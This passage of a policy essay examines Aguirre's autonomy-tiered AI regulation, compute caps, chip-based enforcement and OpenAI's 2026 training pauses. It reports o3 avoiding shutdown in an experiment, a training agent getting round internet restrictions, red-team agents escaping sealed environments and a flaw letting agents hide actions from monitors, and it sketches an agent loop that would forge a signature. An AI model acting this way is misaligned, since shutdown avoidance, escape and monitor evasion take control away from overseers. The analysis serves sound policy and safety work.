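OpenAI's o3 is harder to place. Aguirre lists it as strong in intelligence, and it must also be strong in generality, since he says the older GPT-4 is. That puts it in at least RT-2. OpenAI (2025) trained it to decide when and how to use tools such as web search, though it typically answered in under a minute. Anyone could keep it working longer by running it in a loop, so it probably belongs in RT-3 under the "easily be made to" clause. The difference matters because RT-3 requires a permanent off switch, and o3 was one of the models that avoided shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment.

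The version of Claude Fable 5 that did most of the Bun rewrite is clearly RT-3, so under Aguirre's rules Anthropic would have needed government approval before training it.

### Limits on computation

Regulators could disagree about whether a system is strong in autonomy, so Aguirre adds two limits that they can measure. The first caps the training of any model at 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The second caps the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in 116 days.

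Under the accounting rules, if a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. The speed limit covers all the computation that could have affected an output. The 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 would therefore have counted partly as one system, but only if the people doing the accounts had known about the messages.

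To enforce the limits, Aguirre would use security features in the chips, like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone remotely. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could stop after a certain number of operations unless it received a new permission, so a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the permission. It could also prove its location by answering signed messages. If it answers within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Governments would need cooperation from only a handful of companies, because ASML alone makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips.

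Aguirre admits that the limits would weaken with time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need a tenth of that in two and a half years. The authorities could lower the limits, but they would then have to police a much larger amount of ordinary hardware.

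The limits apply to predictors as well as agents. If Bengio's Scientist AI needed more than 10²⁷ FLOP of training, Aguirre's rules would prohibit it until governments agreed to raise the limit, even if it had no goals. His proposal therefore separates capability from autonomy only within the limits, and restricts capability itself beyond them.

### A short program that makes an agent

Below the limits, the main difficulty is that a strong predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Suppose the hospital has an honest predictor, and somebody writes a program whose goal is to get a new drug to patients by June. The program uses a language model to generate 20 possible next steps, and the predictor to estimate the probability of reaching the goal after each one. It carries out the step with the highest probability, records what happened and starts again. The program would forge a signature if the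 predictor gave that step 38 per cent, compared with 31 for emailing the regulator and 22 for waiting.

Each of the Predictor's answers was honest, and nothing in its training gave it a goal. The goal is in the line of code that picks the largest number. Bengio and colleagues offer guarantees that don't rule out such use, and they expect some useful systems to need agency. They would put that agency in code that people can audit and that the Predictor's guardrail checks. The guardrail might block the forgery, but somebody with a copy of the Predictor could run it without the guardrail.

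Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do. Neither would stop the hospital's program, which only requests the probability of an outcome and needs little planning of its own because the predictor's estimate already accounts for what would happen later. An oracle that gave no such estimates would be no use to a doctor choosing between treatments.

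Developers can make the conversion harder by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting how many questions each account can ask. A job of 2,000 actions with 20 options each takes 40,000 questions, so a limit of 500 a day would stretch it to 80 days. The limit would also slow down honest researchers, and a determined user could open more accounts. If the model's parameters leaked, the limit would no longer apply. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is extremely good.

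A regulator could also license particular uses. A hospital might be allowed to ask a model about drugs as long as a member of staff reads each answer before anyone acts on it. Chips can't enforce that condition, because a meter that counts operations doesn't record whether a person or a program reads the result. Selling the model without tools doesn't help much either, since a customer can write the code to connect them. The licence would depend on inspections and penalties for enforcement, much like a doctor's licence to prescribe.

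Aguirre's penalties would come mainly from liability law. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't careless, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was "passive", which Aguirre defines as able to do very little without direct human control "even under modest modification". Adding a few lines of code to make a predictor act as an agent seems like a modest modification. If courts agreed, they would treat a powerful predictor that anyone could download much like an agent, and the safest way to sell one would be through a service that controlled how customers used it. That seems like the right incentive, though the proposal would permit fewer oracles than it first appears to.

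### Misuse without an agent

These rules don't protect people from a user who wants to do harm. A poisoner can still use a predictor with no goals to find the recipe most likely to work. Human approval, the usual protection against a runaway agent, doesn't help because the attacker is the person approving each step.

Rules based on autonomy can put a dangerous system in too low a tier. An expert virology system that only answers questions is strong in just one property, so it would fall into RT-1, while a general office assistant with expert skills would fall into RT-2 or higher. Aguirre says the virology system should probably go in a higher tier, even though it is narrow and passive, but putting it there requires a separate rule about dangerous subjects.

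Some measures limit both autonomy and misuse. For example, keeping a model on the developer's servers makes it harder for others to run it in an unauthorised agent loop and easier for the developer to refuse dangerous questions. But a government could satisfy every rule about autonomy and still use an obedient oracle to plan a war or find dissidents.

### OpenAI's pauses

A developer controls both its models and their tools, so it can separate the two more easily than a regulator can. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later brought back a more restricted way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks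 on the latest models it intended to release, but continued work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) notes that the company didn't specify which other models this covered, or whether it applied only to tools that reach the internet.

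OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The incident happened 11 days before training resumed, and OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days. The statement also mentions resuming "internal inference", which suggests that customers could keep using agents throughout.

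The burden of the summer measures is clearer than that of the September pause. Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Because that monitoring continues after a pause ends, it may well be a greater burden in the long run than losing 11 days.

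The September decision came close to a rule that permits capability and forbids autonomy, because it was defined by tool use. But OpenAI treated it as time to make repairs. It had teams of agents attack its sealed environments, and some escaped to the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

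Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told Exame that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem. OpenAI's account supports her concern, because it said that the agent broke out even though training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI also responded slowly. Under rules announced in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

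### Duties in existing law

The July and September incidents both happened during testing or training, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered them. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to amend SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. This requirement would depend on how advanced a model is, not on whether it acts on its own.

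Some existing standards do depend on autonomy. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving the system does and whether a person must be ready to take over. The European Union's AI Act mainly sorts systems by the risk of their use, but it also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their level of autonomy as well as their risks and context.

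Aguirre thinks the European law will reduce some risks but do little about superintelligence. The law exempts military AI, its enforcement against American companies is weak, and it doesn't list superintelligence among the risks it prohibits. It also took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He wants legislatures to clarify liability first, because they can do that without waiting for detailed technical standards.

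### Competition and coordination

A country that restricts autonomous systems may fall behind one that doesn't. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Companies face the same pressure from rivals whose agents don't wait for approval, and a company under a national ban could move abroad.

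The strength of this objection depends on whether the winner would control what it built. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 5, winning the race and keeping control at 10, and losing control of a superintelligence at −100. If its rival holds back, racing is better only if the chance of losing control is below about 4.5 per cent. Aguirre thinks the chance is far higher, so in his view a well-informed government would hold back for its own sake. He points out that armies haven't bred genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. According to Condon, Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown, so he would presumably put the chance much lower.

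If a government's rival is racing to build superintelligence anyway, the danger exists whatever that government does, and holding back mostly adds the risk of losing. Even two governments that fear superintelligence therefore need a way to check on each other. Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause that the United States could lift if other countries refused to join. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive reports directly from the chips.

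Coordination is harder for defence, because criminals won't sign an agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). A complete ban on capable autonomous systems would therefore disarm defenders first. Aguirre's RT-3 allows such systems below the computing limits, with government approval. Pachocki adds that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

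In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The agreement might help both governments recognise an incident like OpenAI's, but it would not show either government what the other was training.
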